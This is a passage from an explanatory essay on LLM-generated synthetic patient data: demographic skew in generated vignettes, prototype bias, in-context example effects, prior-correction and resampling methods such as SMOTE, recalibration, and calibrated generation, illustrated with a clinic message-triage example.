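| Multiple sclerosis, US (Qwen-14B) | Women | 97.3% | 75.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| High blood pressure, US (Llama 2 13B) | Men | 95.7% | 52.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| High blood pressure, China (Ernie) | Men | 79.2% | 42.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Diabetes, China (Ernie) | Low education | 84.1% | 45.5% | Liu and colleagues |
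| Diabetes, China (Qwen) | Low education | 14.9% | 45.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| Any patient, UK (small GPT-4 model) | Men | 92.8% | 49% | Veenhuizen and O'Malley |

Nearly all these figures concern what the clinic example called P(c|y), the mix of people within a class. The researchers fixed the disease, just as the clinic fixes the label "urgent", and the model determined who had it. Making the number of urgent messages realistic would not correct this kind of skew.

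### Convincing patients, wrong populations

Reading generated cases one at a time doesn't reveal the assumptions they share. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of the time wrote consultations for ten kinds of plastic surgery. Three clinically trained raters gave the 40 transcripts average scores above 4.5 out of 5 for realism, medical accuracy and five other qualities. Yet all 40 patients were women, none was under 25 or over 65, and ten were called Maria. A majority of women would be expected because several of the operations were breast procedures, but the list also included hand surgery, which men also have.

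Reviewing cases individually is also the usual practice. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, reviewed 72 studies of generated teaching cases and found that most relied on expert judgement, typically from a small panel. An expert can judge whether a 45-year-old John Smith with chest pain is believable, but would have to count the names across all the cases to find that there are 186 Johns.

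Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, measured both things on the same data. Four models filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, on behalf of 120 people described by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model answered for each person 30 times in each of two phrasings, which gave 28,800 questionnaires. Individually, the questionnaires were plausible. Among those with raised scores, only 2.7% broke a diagnostic rule about which symptoms must be present, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

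As a population they were badly off. Keough compared the answers given for cisgender people (those whose gender identity matches their sex at birth) with a national health survey:

| PHQ-8 score | Generated | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 (mild) | 55.3% | 15.4% |
| 10 or more (often the threshold for treatment) | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| 20 or more (severe) | 0 of 14,400 | 0.6% |

At the national rate, about 86 of the 14,400 would have been severe. The full set also included transgender people, and all sixteen of its questionnaires in the severe range were theirs. A model trained on that set could learn that severe depression occurs only in transgender patients, though no one intended this and the pattern would not be visible in any single questionnaire.

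The comparison is imperfect because the prompts described a screening visit, and people at a clinic score higher than a random sample of households. When Keough compared the answers with those of ordinary primary-care patients, about half of the excess in the average score remained. Keough also makes no claim about the overall spread of scores, because repeating one fixed description is not a request for the differences between individuals that a survey records. But a developer who generated training data from those descriptions would get the same narrow set of answers.

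The sarcoidosis vignettes exaggerated a racial difference, but models can also erase one. In the survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. In the models' output, they score 0.13 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.

Keough's set includes the newest models in any of these studies, Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, both December 2025 versions. Stronger models have come out since, and their errors may differ in size. The trend up to that point was mixed. The two newer models placed about half of their cases in the lowest band, where 77% of adults belong, while the older GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 placed under 5% there. Yet Gemini-3-Flash had the highest share of patients above the treatment threshold (23.6%), and DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the real figure (9.4%).

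### Why a request for an example returns a prototype

A prototype is the case that best represents a category, which is different from a case drawn at random. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a generator that always writes the most likely patient will write only women. Each vignette will be plausible on its own, so the absence of men will be apparent only across the whole collection.

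The loss grows as the description gets more detailed. Suppose 60% of the patients are also over 50, 60% have a cough, and the three traits are independent. Then only about 22% of real patients (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) have all three of the most common traits, while 100% of the generated patients do. The other 78% of real patients differ from every example in the file in at least one of these traits.

This is hard to avoid when the model writes about each patient in a separate call. It has no record that the last 40 patients were women, so it can't compensate by making the next one a man. The proportions will be right only if every call has a 60% chance of making the patient a woman.

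One possible culprit is the sampling setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly the software favours likely words. At temperature T, it raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low temperatures therefore make likely words even likelier. At 0.7, the setting Zack and colleagues used, a model whose own probabilities were 60% "woman" and 40% "man" would write:

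0.6^(1/0.7) / [0.6^(1/0.7) + 0.4^(1/0.7)] ≈ 0.64

That is 64% women, a small change. Getting to 97% would take a temperature of about 0.12. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and Zack and colleagues found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 made no substantial difference. So the skew must already be in the model's probabilities.

The bias probably comes from the text that models learn from. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) points out that general-purpose models learn regularities of language rather than calculating from population statistics, and that textbooks and teaching cases disproportionately present mood and anxiety disorders as women's conditions. A teaching case is supposed to be memorable and typical, so each author has good reason to pick the classic patient. When thousands of authors do this, almost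 every patient in the resulting text is the classic one.

This also explains why the generated prototype often isn't the most common real patient. In China, most people with high blood pressure are women, yet 79% of the patients Ernie generated with the condition were men. The most common PHQ-8 score among US adults is 0, but the most common generated score was 8. People with no symptoms are common, but they are poor examples of someone filling in a depression questionnaire.

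For race, a confusion between two probabilities would produce the same pattern. When Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 vignettes, they found remarks that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, and no figures. Such a remark concerns P(disease|group), the risk within the group. Writing a realistic set of patients requires P(group|disease), the group's share of the patients. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population and has twice everyone else's risk:

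(0.13 × 2) / (0.13 × 2 + 0.87 × 1) ≈ 0.23

The remark is true, but 77% of patients come from outside the group. A generator that picks the patient's race from the association alone could write only patients who belong to it. Docking and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may even strengthen stereotypes by bringing up such associations each time. This explanation would fit the higher figures for the reasoning models, but twenty vignettes from one model are not enough to establish it.

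A prototype can also come from the person who designs the prompts. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) describes a system that builds psychiatric cases from a particular theory of how a disorder works. The paper acknowledges that every vignette inherits the theory's assumptions and gaps. It presents this as an advantage because the choices are explicit, but cautions against reading the results as a general account of "what PTSD looks like". The system also used the same language model to write and check each vignette. One model's vignettes all passed on the first attempt, which could mean that they were good or that the model tends to accept its own writing.

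### How examples in the prompt change the mix

Putting real examples in the prompt pulls the output away from the prototype. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe the generated data as a mixture of two distributions. In simplified notation:

P(generated) = (1 − α) × P(own) + α × P(prompt)

P(own) is the distribution of what the model writes without examples, and P(prompt) is the distribution among the examples it is given. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how far the examples override P(own), and it depends on the number of examples.

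If that is right, a group's share of the output should rise linearly with its share of the examples, with slope α. Recasens and colleagues tested this with table rows instead of prose, using the format of a US census dataset that lists attributes such as age, education, occupation, race and income. They gave 20 to 80 example rows to four open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and varied how many of the rows described Black people. They matched the other attributes in the examples to the model's own output without examples, so that only race changed. They requested two new rows in each call.

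With 80 examples, the share of Black people in the output rose roughly in a straight line for all four models. The measured slope, calculated from the overall shift in the distribution, increased with the number of examples in every model. In a related experiment with IBM's Granite-8B model, ten examples barely changed the output, while 80 changed it nearly in proportion, so α in the formula went from near 0 to near 1.

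The models also picked up links between attributes. When Recasens and colleagues raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept it at half among the men, the share also rose among the women the models generated. Among the generated men it mostly stayed near half, though it rose with some of the smaller models. Deleting an instruction to mirror the examples' distributions didn't stop the effect.

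The straight line is an approximation. In one set of tests, the researchers replaced 30% or 60% of the 80 examples with records that tied a particular group to a particular outcome. With the model Mixtral-8x7B and criminal records, the gap between the groups' outcome rates shifted by 10 points at 30% and 20 points at 60%, in line with the formula. With thyroid records, it shifted by 15 points at both levels.

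Suppose that 60% of patients with the disease are women, but the generator writes 97% women without examples, and the clinic supplies examples with the correct share. If α is 0.2, the output is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90% women. If α is 0.9, it is about 64%. Biomedical researchers who use this technique typically supply two to five examples. If messages behave like table rows, that is few enough for the generator's defaults to dominate. Whether they do is very uncertain, since messages are far less constrained than rows and the experiments didn't use the largest models.

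Adding examples replaces the model's skew with whatever skew the examples have. If every urgent sample concerns chest pain, 80 of them will distort the generated data more than five would. A clinic that has 80 representative, labelled messages also already has much of the data it wanted from the generator.

### Does a skewed vignette show a false belief?

One objection is that the counts show how models respond when asked for an example, and reveal little about what they would say if asked for the rate. A doctor asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis might describe a Black woman while knowing that many patients are neither Black nor female. Zack and colleagues label the shares in their vignettes "GPT-4 estimated" prevalence, which makes it easy to confuse examples with estimates of the rate. Docking and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge that models may produce prototypical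 cases instead of representative samples.

Three requests would help distinguish the possibilities: one for a single case, one for a case or set of cases that reflects the real distribution, and one for the rate itself.

The vignettes cover the first. Several researchers have tried the second, with poor results. GPT-4's proportions barely changed when Zack and colleagues told it to consider how common the disease was in each group. Telling it to avoid bias increased the shares of women and Black patients for every disease, regardless of the real figures. Keough asked for answers based on statistical likelihood and named federal sources, but the scores were still too high.

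In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign race according to the real distribution. All five deviated significantly from it for all ten conditions tested. They measured the gap with the chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. With five racial categories, random draws from the real distribution would average about 4. GPT-4.1 came closest, with an average of 152.

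The objection still applies to these tests because the models were asked for one patient at a time. A model can't make a single patient 60% female, and if it picks the most likely option in each call, the total will be wrong even if it has learned the correct proportions. Supplying the exact figure may not help either. In the test with a stated target of 50.5% women, four of five models wrote women almost every time. A fairer version of the second request would ask for 100 patients in one response, so that the earlier patients are in the model's context when it writes the next one. Docking and colleagues similarly suggest showing the model its earlier cases, but leave this for future research.

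The evidence for the third request is only indirect. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned no figures in its reasoning, but a model may be able to state a rate that it doesn't bring up while writing a vignette. The counts therefore can't show whether a generator lacks the right figure or has it and doesn't use it.

For a developer, the difference matters mainly in choosing a remedy. If the generator's stated rate is accurate, a script can use it to draw each patient's sex or race before requesting the text, which is the starting point of calibrated generation. If it isn't, the rate has to come from real data. Either way, the downstream model is trained on the vignettes, not on the generator's stated rate, and 81% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis vignettes described Black women.

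## The view that wrong proportions can be corrected after training

Investigators in case-control studies recruit far more ill people than a random sample would contain. If a disease affects one person in 200, a random sample of 1,000 would include about five cases, too few to learn much from, so investigators might recruit 500 people with the disease and 500 without. They know the resulting 50% isn't the real prevalence because they chose it themselves.

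The clinic can defend its equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages in the same way. If the proportions are the only error, a short formula corrects it exactly, without retraining the model.

### The correction

For a message x, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(urgent|x) / P(not urgent|x) = [P(x|urgent) / P(x|not urgent)] × [P(urgent) / P(not urgent)]

The left side is the odds that this message is urgent. The first bracket compares how often such a message occurs among urgent messages and among the others. The second bracket is the *prior odds*, which depend only on prevalence. Under label shift, the first bracket is the same in the generated file and in the clinic, so a model that has learned the file well is wrong only about the prior odds. Dividing by the file's prior odds and multiplying by the clinic's gives:

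true odds = model odds × (real prior odds / training prior odds)

If the model gives a message a score of 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1. The prior odds were 1 in the training data but are 1/19 at 5% prevalence, so the corrected odds are 4/19, a probability of about 0.17. The same correction turns a score of 0.95 into exactly 0.50.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved this result for two classes. A year later, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's predicted probability by the ratio of its real share to its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Most machine learning research assumes that training and test data come from the same population, and Elkan calls it remarkable that his result doesn't require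 this. He also considers a developer who, like the clinic, doesn't know the base rate when training, and finds it reasonable to train on equal numbers and adjust later.

The correction multiplies every message's odds of being urgent by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. The clinic could therefore leave the scores alone and move the threshold instead, with the same effect. If a nurse will accept nine false alarms for each urgent message found, the model should flag any message whose true probability of being urgent is at least 10%, which corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.68.

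Some errors in context can be corrected in the same way. Suppose that 10% of messages from new mothers are urgent, compared with 4% of everyone else's, but that half of each group's messages in the generated file are urgent. Correcting each group separately changes a score of 0.80 to 0.31 for a new mother and 0.14 for anyone else. This requires the real urgency rate for every group and a model whose scores are accurate within each group of generated messages.

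### When nobody knows the prevalence

A clinic that has never counted its urgent messages can still count flags. If r is the share of messages that the model flags and π is the prevalence, then:

r = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model flags 12% of a month's messages and had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on generated messages. The estimated prevalence is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 2.5%. But if its sensitivity on real messages is 72% and its specificity is 92%, the estimate becomes (0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.92 − 1), or 6.25%. After correcting for prevalence, a score of 0.80 becomes a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.09. Someone has to label real messages to determine which estimate is right, because more generated messages cannot settle it.

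The formula occasionally gives an impossible answer, which is a useful warning. If the model had flagged only 8% of messages, the 90% figures would imply a prevalence of −2.5%, and the clinic would know that the figures were wrong or that its sample was too small. At the 12% it did flag, the answer is wrong but plausible, so the clinic gets no such warning.

Errors in r affect the estimate more when the classifier is weak, because the denominator is smaller. For the triage tool with a sensitivity and specificity of about 59% each on Medicaid messages, the denominator is 0.18, so an error of one percentage point in r changes the estimated prevalence by more than five points.

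This way of estimating prevalence was already standard when Saerens and colleagues described it as the confusion matrix method, after the table that counts a classifier's decisions against the true classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that under label shift the estimates converge on the true proportions as data accumulates, even if the predictor is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, provided that its confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, as they would if flags were random. A poor model is therefore acceptable if its error rates are known, but a clinic that measures those rates on generated messages may not know the rates for real ones.

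Saerens and colleagues proposed a procedure that uses the scores instead of a count of flags. It starts from the training proportions, corrects the probability of every new case, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. If the clinic's model produced only two scores, 0.9 for the 12% of messages it flags and 0.1 for the rest, the estimates would start at 50%, fall to 19.6%, 10.6% and 7.3%, and eventually settle at 2.5%, the same result as the formula's. The procedure can use more information when the scores are finely graded.

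They tested both methods on an artificial dataset, training a neural network on 500 cases of each class and then applying it to test sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of cases. When the real share was 10%, the iterative procedure estimated 14.7% on average, and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. At 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. Even with its rough estimates, the iterative procedure raised the share of correct classifications in the 10% test sets from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true proportions would have given.

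Label shift held exactly in this experiment, so something else caused the overestimates. The confusion matrix method probably overestimated because the researchers measured error rates on the training cases, which a model usually classifies better than new ones. Estimates for rare classes can therefore be off by half or more even in ideal conditions.

Labelling a random sample of real messages is often simpler. If 20 out of 400 turn out to be urgent, the prevalence is probably between 3% and 8%, and a score of 0.80 means a probability between about 0.12 and 0.25. That may be good enough for a nurse's work queue. The same sample gives a much less precise estimate of sensitivity because it contains only 20 urgent messages. If the model flags 14 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 48% to 85%. Once a clinic has better figures, it can use the flag count to track the prevalence from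 month to month without further labelling.

### Testing the assumption on resampled data

All these methods assume label shift. Resampling experiments test this assumption by taking real data with known proportions and changing those proportions. Researchers can raise the share of positive cases from 5% to 50%, for example, in several ways. *Random undersampling* deletes negative cases at random, which leaves the mix of cases within each class unchanged on average and so produces an almost pure label shift. *Random oversampling* duplicates positive cases. *SMOTE*, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new positive cases.

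SMOTE, introduced in 2002, creates new records of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. For each record a, it picks b at random from the five most similar records of that class, draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1, and creates the record a + λ(b − a). *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited the original paper by November 2026, half of them outside computer science.

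Records made this way are slightly too close to the average. If b were a random member of the class, the new records would have only two-thirds of the real variance, because (1 − λ)² + λ² averages 2/3. Choosing close neighbours reduces the shrinkage, but when records have many variables, even the closest neighbour may be far away. Intharah and colleagues summarise theoretical work showing that the synthetic records generally do not follow the distribution of the real class and become sparser towards its edges. SMOTE therefore changes the cases as well as the proportions, though only mildly compared with a language model that writes patients from scratch.

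The first detailed results are for logistic regression, a simple model that adds weighted predictors to get the log-odds of an outcome. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used it in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. Their data came from 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had cancer. They trained the model on the original data and on data balanced in each of the three ways, then tested it on women from the original population.

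They reported two numbers that separate different kinds of miscalibration. The *calibration intercept* is the constant that, added to the model's log-odds, would make its predictions right on average. It should be 0. The *calibration slope* is the factor by which the log-odds must be multiplied to correct their spread. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

The intercept was 0.06 with the original data, −1.32 with SMOTE and −1.50 with undersampling. The prior correction predicts this shift. The training set had 518 cancers among 2,695 women, so the natural logarithm of the real prior odds is −1.44. The test set's slightly higher share of cancers gives −1.34. The wrong prevalence therefore explains nearly all of the average error.

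Balancing the classes did not help the model tell them apart. A common measure of this is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It averaged 0.79 to 0.80 whichever training set the model learned from. At the usual threshold of 50%, balancing raised the share of cancers the model found from 31% to about 70%, but lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in its training data, had a similar effect.

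That may be why balancing remains so popular. In Intharah and colleagues' own benchmark, SMOTE beat unmodified data in 83.5% of comparisons on a score that combines sensitivity and specificity at the default threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUC. They also estimate that 37% of applications create the synthetic records before setting test data aside, which puts blends of test cases in the training set and inflates the results. Elkan argued in 2001 that rebalancing does little for standard methods, and recommended learning from the data as given and setting the threshold afterwards. The clinic couldn't follow this advice because it had no real data to learn from, and the evidence against resampling real records doesn't show that it should have generated its messages in a different proportion.

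### More flexible models

In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six algorithms, including random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees. They simulated 18 situations with 2,000 datasets each. When positive cases made up 20% or 2% of the data, almost every model trained on balanced data overestimated risk. The exception was a random forest trained on duplicated cases, which was often well calibrated in the simulations but lost that advantage when the researchers predicted deaths among real intensive care patients.

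Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on real patients in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained models for ten clinical problems, from undiagnosed diabetes to death from sepsis, using data on 605,842 patients. The original developers took part in some cases. The typical change in AUC was a drop of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and the predicted probabilities became clearly less accurate. Undersampling improved the AUC for one of the ten problems, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91.

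Their results for undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the participants had, show the difference between changing proportions and changing cases. These are the figures for AutoGluon, a system that trains several kinds of model and combines them:

| Training data | AUC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Negative cases deleted at random | 0.84 | −3.51 | 1.01 |
| Positive cases duplicated | 0.82 | −1.36 | 0.62 |
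| Positive cases added by SMOTE | 0.73 | −2.04 | 0.17 |

Undersampling left the ranking and the slope unchanged and shifted the intercept by about the amount expected from the logarithm of the prior odds, −3.18. Someone who knew that 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes could correct this model with the formula. SMOTE made the predictions severely overconfident and made the model worse at distinguishing who had diabetes. This was the most extreme result in the study, and with most of the other models SMOTE lowered the AUC by 0.03 or less.

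SMOTE also shifts the probabilities of flexible models less than the formula assumes. For a boosted-tree model that predicts death within 48 hours in intensive care, where 4.6% of the records are positive, the formula implies an intercept of −3.03. Undersampling gave −3.16, but SMOTE gave only −0.36. Applying the full correction to the SMOTE model would make its predicted odds about 14 times too low on average. This is probably because decision trees can raise the predicted risk in the small regions that the synthetic records occupy and leave it low elsewhere. Logistic regression has to fit one smooth trend, so its probabilities shift by nearly the full amount.

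In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the formula on models trained with SMOTE. Liu measured *expected calibration error*, which is calculated by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gaps between each band's average prediction and its observed share of positives, weighted by the number of cases. Across five datasets and two kinds of tree model, SMOTE raised the error from 0.052 to 0.061. For boosted trees, the prior correction did not significantly change the error, which was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after the correction. On one dataset, the correction raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082.

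Liu's explanation, offered as a hypothesis, is that SMOTE violates the formula's assumption that the cases within the rare class stay the same. This is plausible and fits the intensive care figures, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The boosted models already had an error of 0.082 without resampling, and the prior correction cannot fix a model that would be overconfident even on its own training population.

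Undersampling a dataset in which only 34 of 2,417 records were positive produced by far the worst result in the study, raising the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, about 50 records, because a control model trained on a random balanced sample of the same size did just as badly (0.397). But the control sample also had the wrong prevalence, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prevalence from that of size. An unbalanced sample of 50 records could in principle separate them, but it would usually contain at most one positive record.

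Very small training sets do harm of their own. In one simulation by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, undersampling left about 25 cases of each class for a model with 24 predictors, and adjusting the intercept afterwards did not fix the model. A developer who generates data can avoid this problem by generating more.

### Does recalibration repair the damage?

When the formula fails, developers can use *recalibration* instead. They run the model on labelled real cases that it did not train on, compare its scores with the actual outcomes, and adjust the scores to match. If 17% of the messages that scored about 0.80 turn out to be urgent, 0.80 becomes 0.17. Developers don't need to know why the scores were wrong or whether label shift holds.

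Recalibration worked well in Liu's experiments. *Platt scaling*, which fits an intercept and a slope, reduced the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. *Isotonic regression*, which fits any curve that never falls, reduced it to 0.025. Liu concludes that a single recalibration step eliminates the damage, but Carriero and colleagues concluded that recalibration often failed to repair the damage from balancing.

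Much of this disagreement arises because they use the same word for different procedures. Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept. That made the predictions right on average in every simulation but could not change the slopes, which SMOTE had often pushed well below 1. Platt scaling also corrects the slope, so it would probably have removed much of the damage they found to be permanent. Andersen and colleagues left the comparison of recalibration methods to future work, so their large collection of real patient data doesn't resolve the disagreement.

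Liu's repaired models did not end up better than ordinary ones, however. Their calibration error was lower than the 0.052 of models trained on untouched data, but Liu never recalibrated the latter, which might have improved as much. SMOTE had raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because Liu reserved 30% of the training data for the recalibration.

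A more basic objection comes from Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*. They worked out how adding synthetic positive cases changes the odds that a well-fitted model assigns to each kind of case x. The odds go up by this factor:

1 + (w/π) × g(x)/f(x)

Here π is the real share of positive cases, w is the amount of synthetic positive cases added, on the same scale, f(x) is how common x is among real positive cases, and g(x) is how common it is among synthetic ones. If the two distributions match, g(x)/f(x) is 1 everywhere, so the factor is a constant and the prior correction removes it. Otherwise, the factor varies from one kind of case to another.

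Suppose the clinic did have some real messages, 5% of them urgent, and added enough generated urgent ones to make the classes equal. Then w/π is 18, and the constant factor would be 19. If chest pain is twice as common among the generated urgent messages as among the real ones, its factor is 1 + 18 × 2, or 37, and dividing by 19 leaves the odds for chest pain almost double what they should be. For an urgent complaint that the generator never wrote about, the factor is 1, so dividing by 19 leaves its odds at 1/19 of what they should be. If the file had no real messages, the model would have no urgent examples of that complaint to learn from.

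Hassanat and colleagues tested this on five real datasets by shifting each logistic regression model's log-odds by the best possible constant. Even so, 86% of the models trained with synthetic cases remained worse calibrated than those trained on the original data. This doesn't contradict Liu, because a constant shift again adjusts only the intercept. But Hassanat and colleagues also prove that, if the factor varies among cases that get the same score, no adjustment of the score, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression, can make the probabilities right.

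Whether that counts as a failure of calibration depends on the definition. In a hypothetical set of 100 messages that all score 0.80, half mention chest pain, and 4% of those are urgent. The other half mention sudden confusion, and 30% of those are urgent. Recalibration changes the score to 0.17, which is correct on average but wrong for each half. Liu's measure would show no error. Hassanat and colleagues require the probability to be right for each kind of message, so by their standard the model is still miscalibrated. The average is enough for a manager planning how many nurses to employ, but a nurse deciding which patient to call first needs the probability for each kind of message.

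### What no adjustment of the scores can restore

Platt scaling keeps messages in the model's order, as long as higher scores go with higher risk, and isotonic regression can create ties between neighbouring messages but can't reverse their order. Recalibration therefore can't move an urgent message above a harmless one that outranks it. If the generated urgent messages all described dramatic symptoms, the model may score a message from a patient who has felt "off" since changing pills below a request to move an appointment. Lowering the threshold far enough would flag the patient's message, but also every message ranked above it. So if a model has learned only from clear-cut cases, recalibration can make its probabilities match observed rates but can't remove the spectrum bias.

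Labelled real messages would at least reveal the problem, since urgent ones would keep turning up among the low scores. Fixing it takes new information, such as training examples of the missing kind, or an additional variable like the date of the last prescription change. Hassanat and colleagues say something similar about synthetic records in general. They tested 91 ways of making them, and in none of 17 combinations of dataset and model did the best one significantly outperform simple alternatives such as moving the threshold. They argue that a method which only recombines the available sample cannot add information about the rare class, and that a generator could do so only by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere. (Their title is harsher than their evidence. They call a synthetic case "invalid" if it lies where negative cases predominate, and by that test real positive cases fail about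 as often.)

A language model does bring in outside knowledge, because its training text covers far more illnesses than any clinic's sample. It might therefore supply the missing kinds of message, or only stereotypes of them. These experiments can't show which, because they all used tables of measurements. Intharah and colleagues describe the independent evidence as thin even for learned generators of tables. SMOTE places each synthetic record between real records of the same class, whereas nothing ties a generated message to a real patient. The errors that remain after correcting the prevalence could therefore be considerably larger for generated text.

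If the clinic's model has a sensitivity of 60% on real messages, it leaves 875 out of 1,000 messages unflagged, and 20 of those are urgent. If the model has learned nothing about messages like these 20, they are scattered at random among the 875, and a nurse would have to read about 440 messages to find half of them. Recalibrating the scores would not reduce that number.

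## The view that designed data can represent the world better than collected data

If the clinic's model misses patients who just feel "off" after a change of pills, a designer can use a generator to write a few hundred messages like theirs, while a real archive might contain two or none. People who favour designed data add that the archive was never a neutral sample of the world, and that its assumptions are harder to see than those in a prompt or script.

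### Assumptions in collected data

Data collected from real patients include only people who sought care and whose cases someone recorded and labelled. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.2 million assessments from Germany's medical on-call service. Even a record of first contacts this large covers only people who knew about the service and could use its phone line, website or desks. The software also offers a fixed list of 121 symptoms, and some callers may have exaggerated theirs.

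Some groups are also missing from real data more often than others. Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data*, note that health datasets include marginalised groups at lower rates, and that when a model is trained for the best average result, predicting accurately for a small group improves that result very little. This does harm when the groups differ. Earlier research they cite found that diabetes was twice as strongly associated with cardiovascular events in Hispanic adults as in White adults.

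A small random sample of consultation notes is likely to miss rare diseases. If one consultation in 10,000 concerns a particular disease, a random sample of 500 notes has about a 5% chance of including it. In *SynGP500*, Songsiritat (2025) instead took conditions from the national curriculum for Australian general practitioners, which lists what they must be able to recognise, and had GPT-5 write 500 consultation notes. The list includes Addison's disease and giant cell arteritis, which a single practice seldom sees. Songsiritat argues that a designer can create such examples "unconstrained by natural disease prevalence".

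A designer can also change an assumption. Warner, LeDue and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator*, keep many of their tool's lists and probabilities in one file that any user can edit, whereas no hospital has such a file for its referral habits.

### Drawing the facts before writing the text

*Calibrated generation* takes the choice of cases away from the language model. A script draws the facts of each case from outside statistics, and the model only puts them into words. For the clinic, this would follow the split into prevalence, context and presentation:

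1. Draw the label, making it "urgent" with a probability of 5%.
2. Draw the patient's age, sex and circumstances from the distribution for that label.
3. Draw the setting, such as who is writing and whether the patient has recently left hospital.
4. Draw the symptoms, using figures on how often each one occurs with the problem in question.
5. Give the results to the model and ask it to write the message without adding any facts.
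6. Count what came out and compare it with the statistics.

Because code does the drawing, the model never has to produce a proportion.

Warner and colleagues built a system that generates psychiatric interviews with simulated patients from British Columbia. Their script draws each patient's demographic details from regional statistics and picks a name using census figures for ethnicity. Llama 3.3 then writes the patient's life story, and two copies of the model act out the interview. Among 1,000 generated patients, the shares by ethnicity, age, disability, relationship status and parenthood did not differ significantly from the regional figures. This suggests only that the code works, since a script that samples from a set of statistics should reproduce them.

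Although the tool is for psychiatry, the psychiatric diagnoses are the part of its data without a statistical basis. The script draws them at random, one to three per patient, because Warner and colleagues lacked reliable data on how common each one is in each group. The list of diagnoses and medicines came from ChatGPT, with manual corrections.

Songsiritat weighted the choice of cases by a national survey of Australian general practice, then compared the resulting notes with the survey across 28 categories of complaint. Most shares were within one or two percentage points of the survey's, but a gap that size is large when the share itself is small. Depression, for example, accounts for 2.6% of the notes, twice its 1.3% share of real consultations. The category "Other", which holds everything outside the 27 named complaints, makes up 28.1% of the notes and 40.4% of consultations. Songsiritat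 attributes this difference to a deliberate emphasis on the curriculum, but it still leaves a dataset meant to cover uncommon problems with too few of the complaints outside the survey's list.

Seidel and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from real cases to text. They grouped a random sample of 50,000 assessments into 593 clusters of similar cases. They kept the 498 clusters with at least 30 assessments, plus 16 smaller ones containing only emergencies. An optimisation procedure then built one representative case for each cluster, close to its centre but with as many answered questions as possible. GPT-4.1 turned each case's answers into a short vignette, which was weighted by the number of assessments in its cluster. The 514 vignettes represent 96.8% of the sample. They are intended for testing triage software, but the same method could produce training data.

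This design gives the model little opportunity to invent information. When the researchers compared 50 vignettes with the 761 answers they were based on, they found one invented statement, four distortions and 24 omissions. Nearly all the omissions concerned the same routine question.

| Dataset | Compared with real figures | Not compared with real figures |
|---|---|---|
| Songsiritat | Type of complaint | Setting, remoteness and writing style (varied by the designer); clinical details (GPT-5) |
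| Warner and colleagues | Ethnicity, age, disability, relationship status, parenthood | Diagnoses (random); life story and answers (Llama 3.3) |
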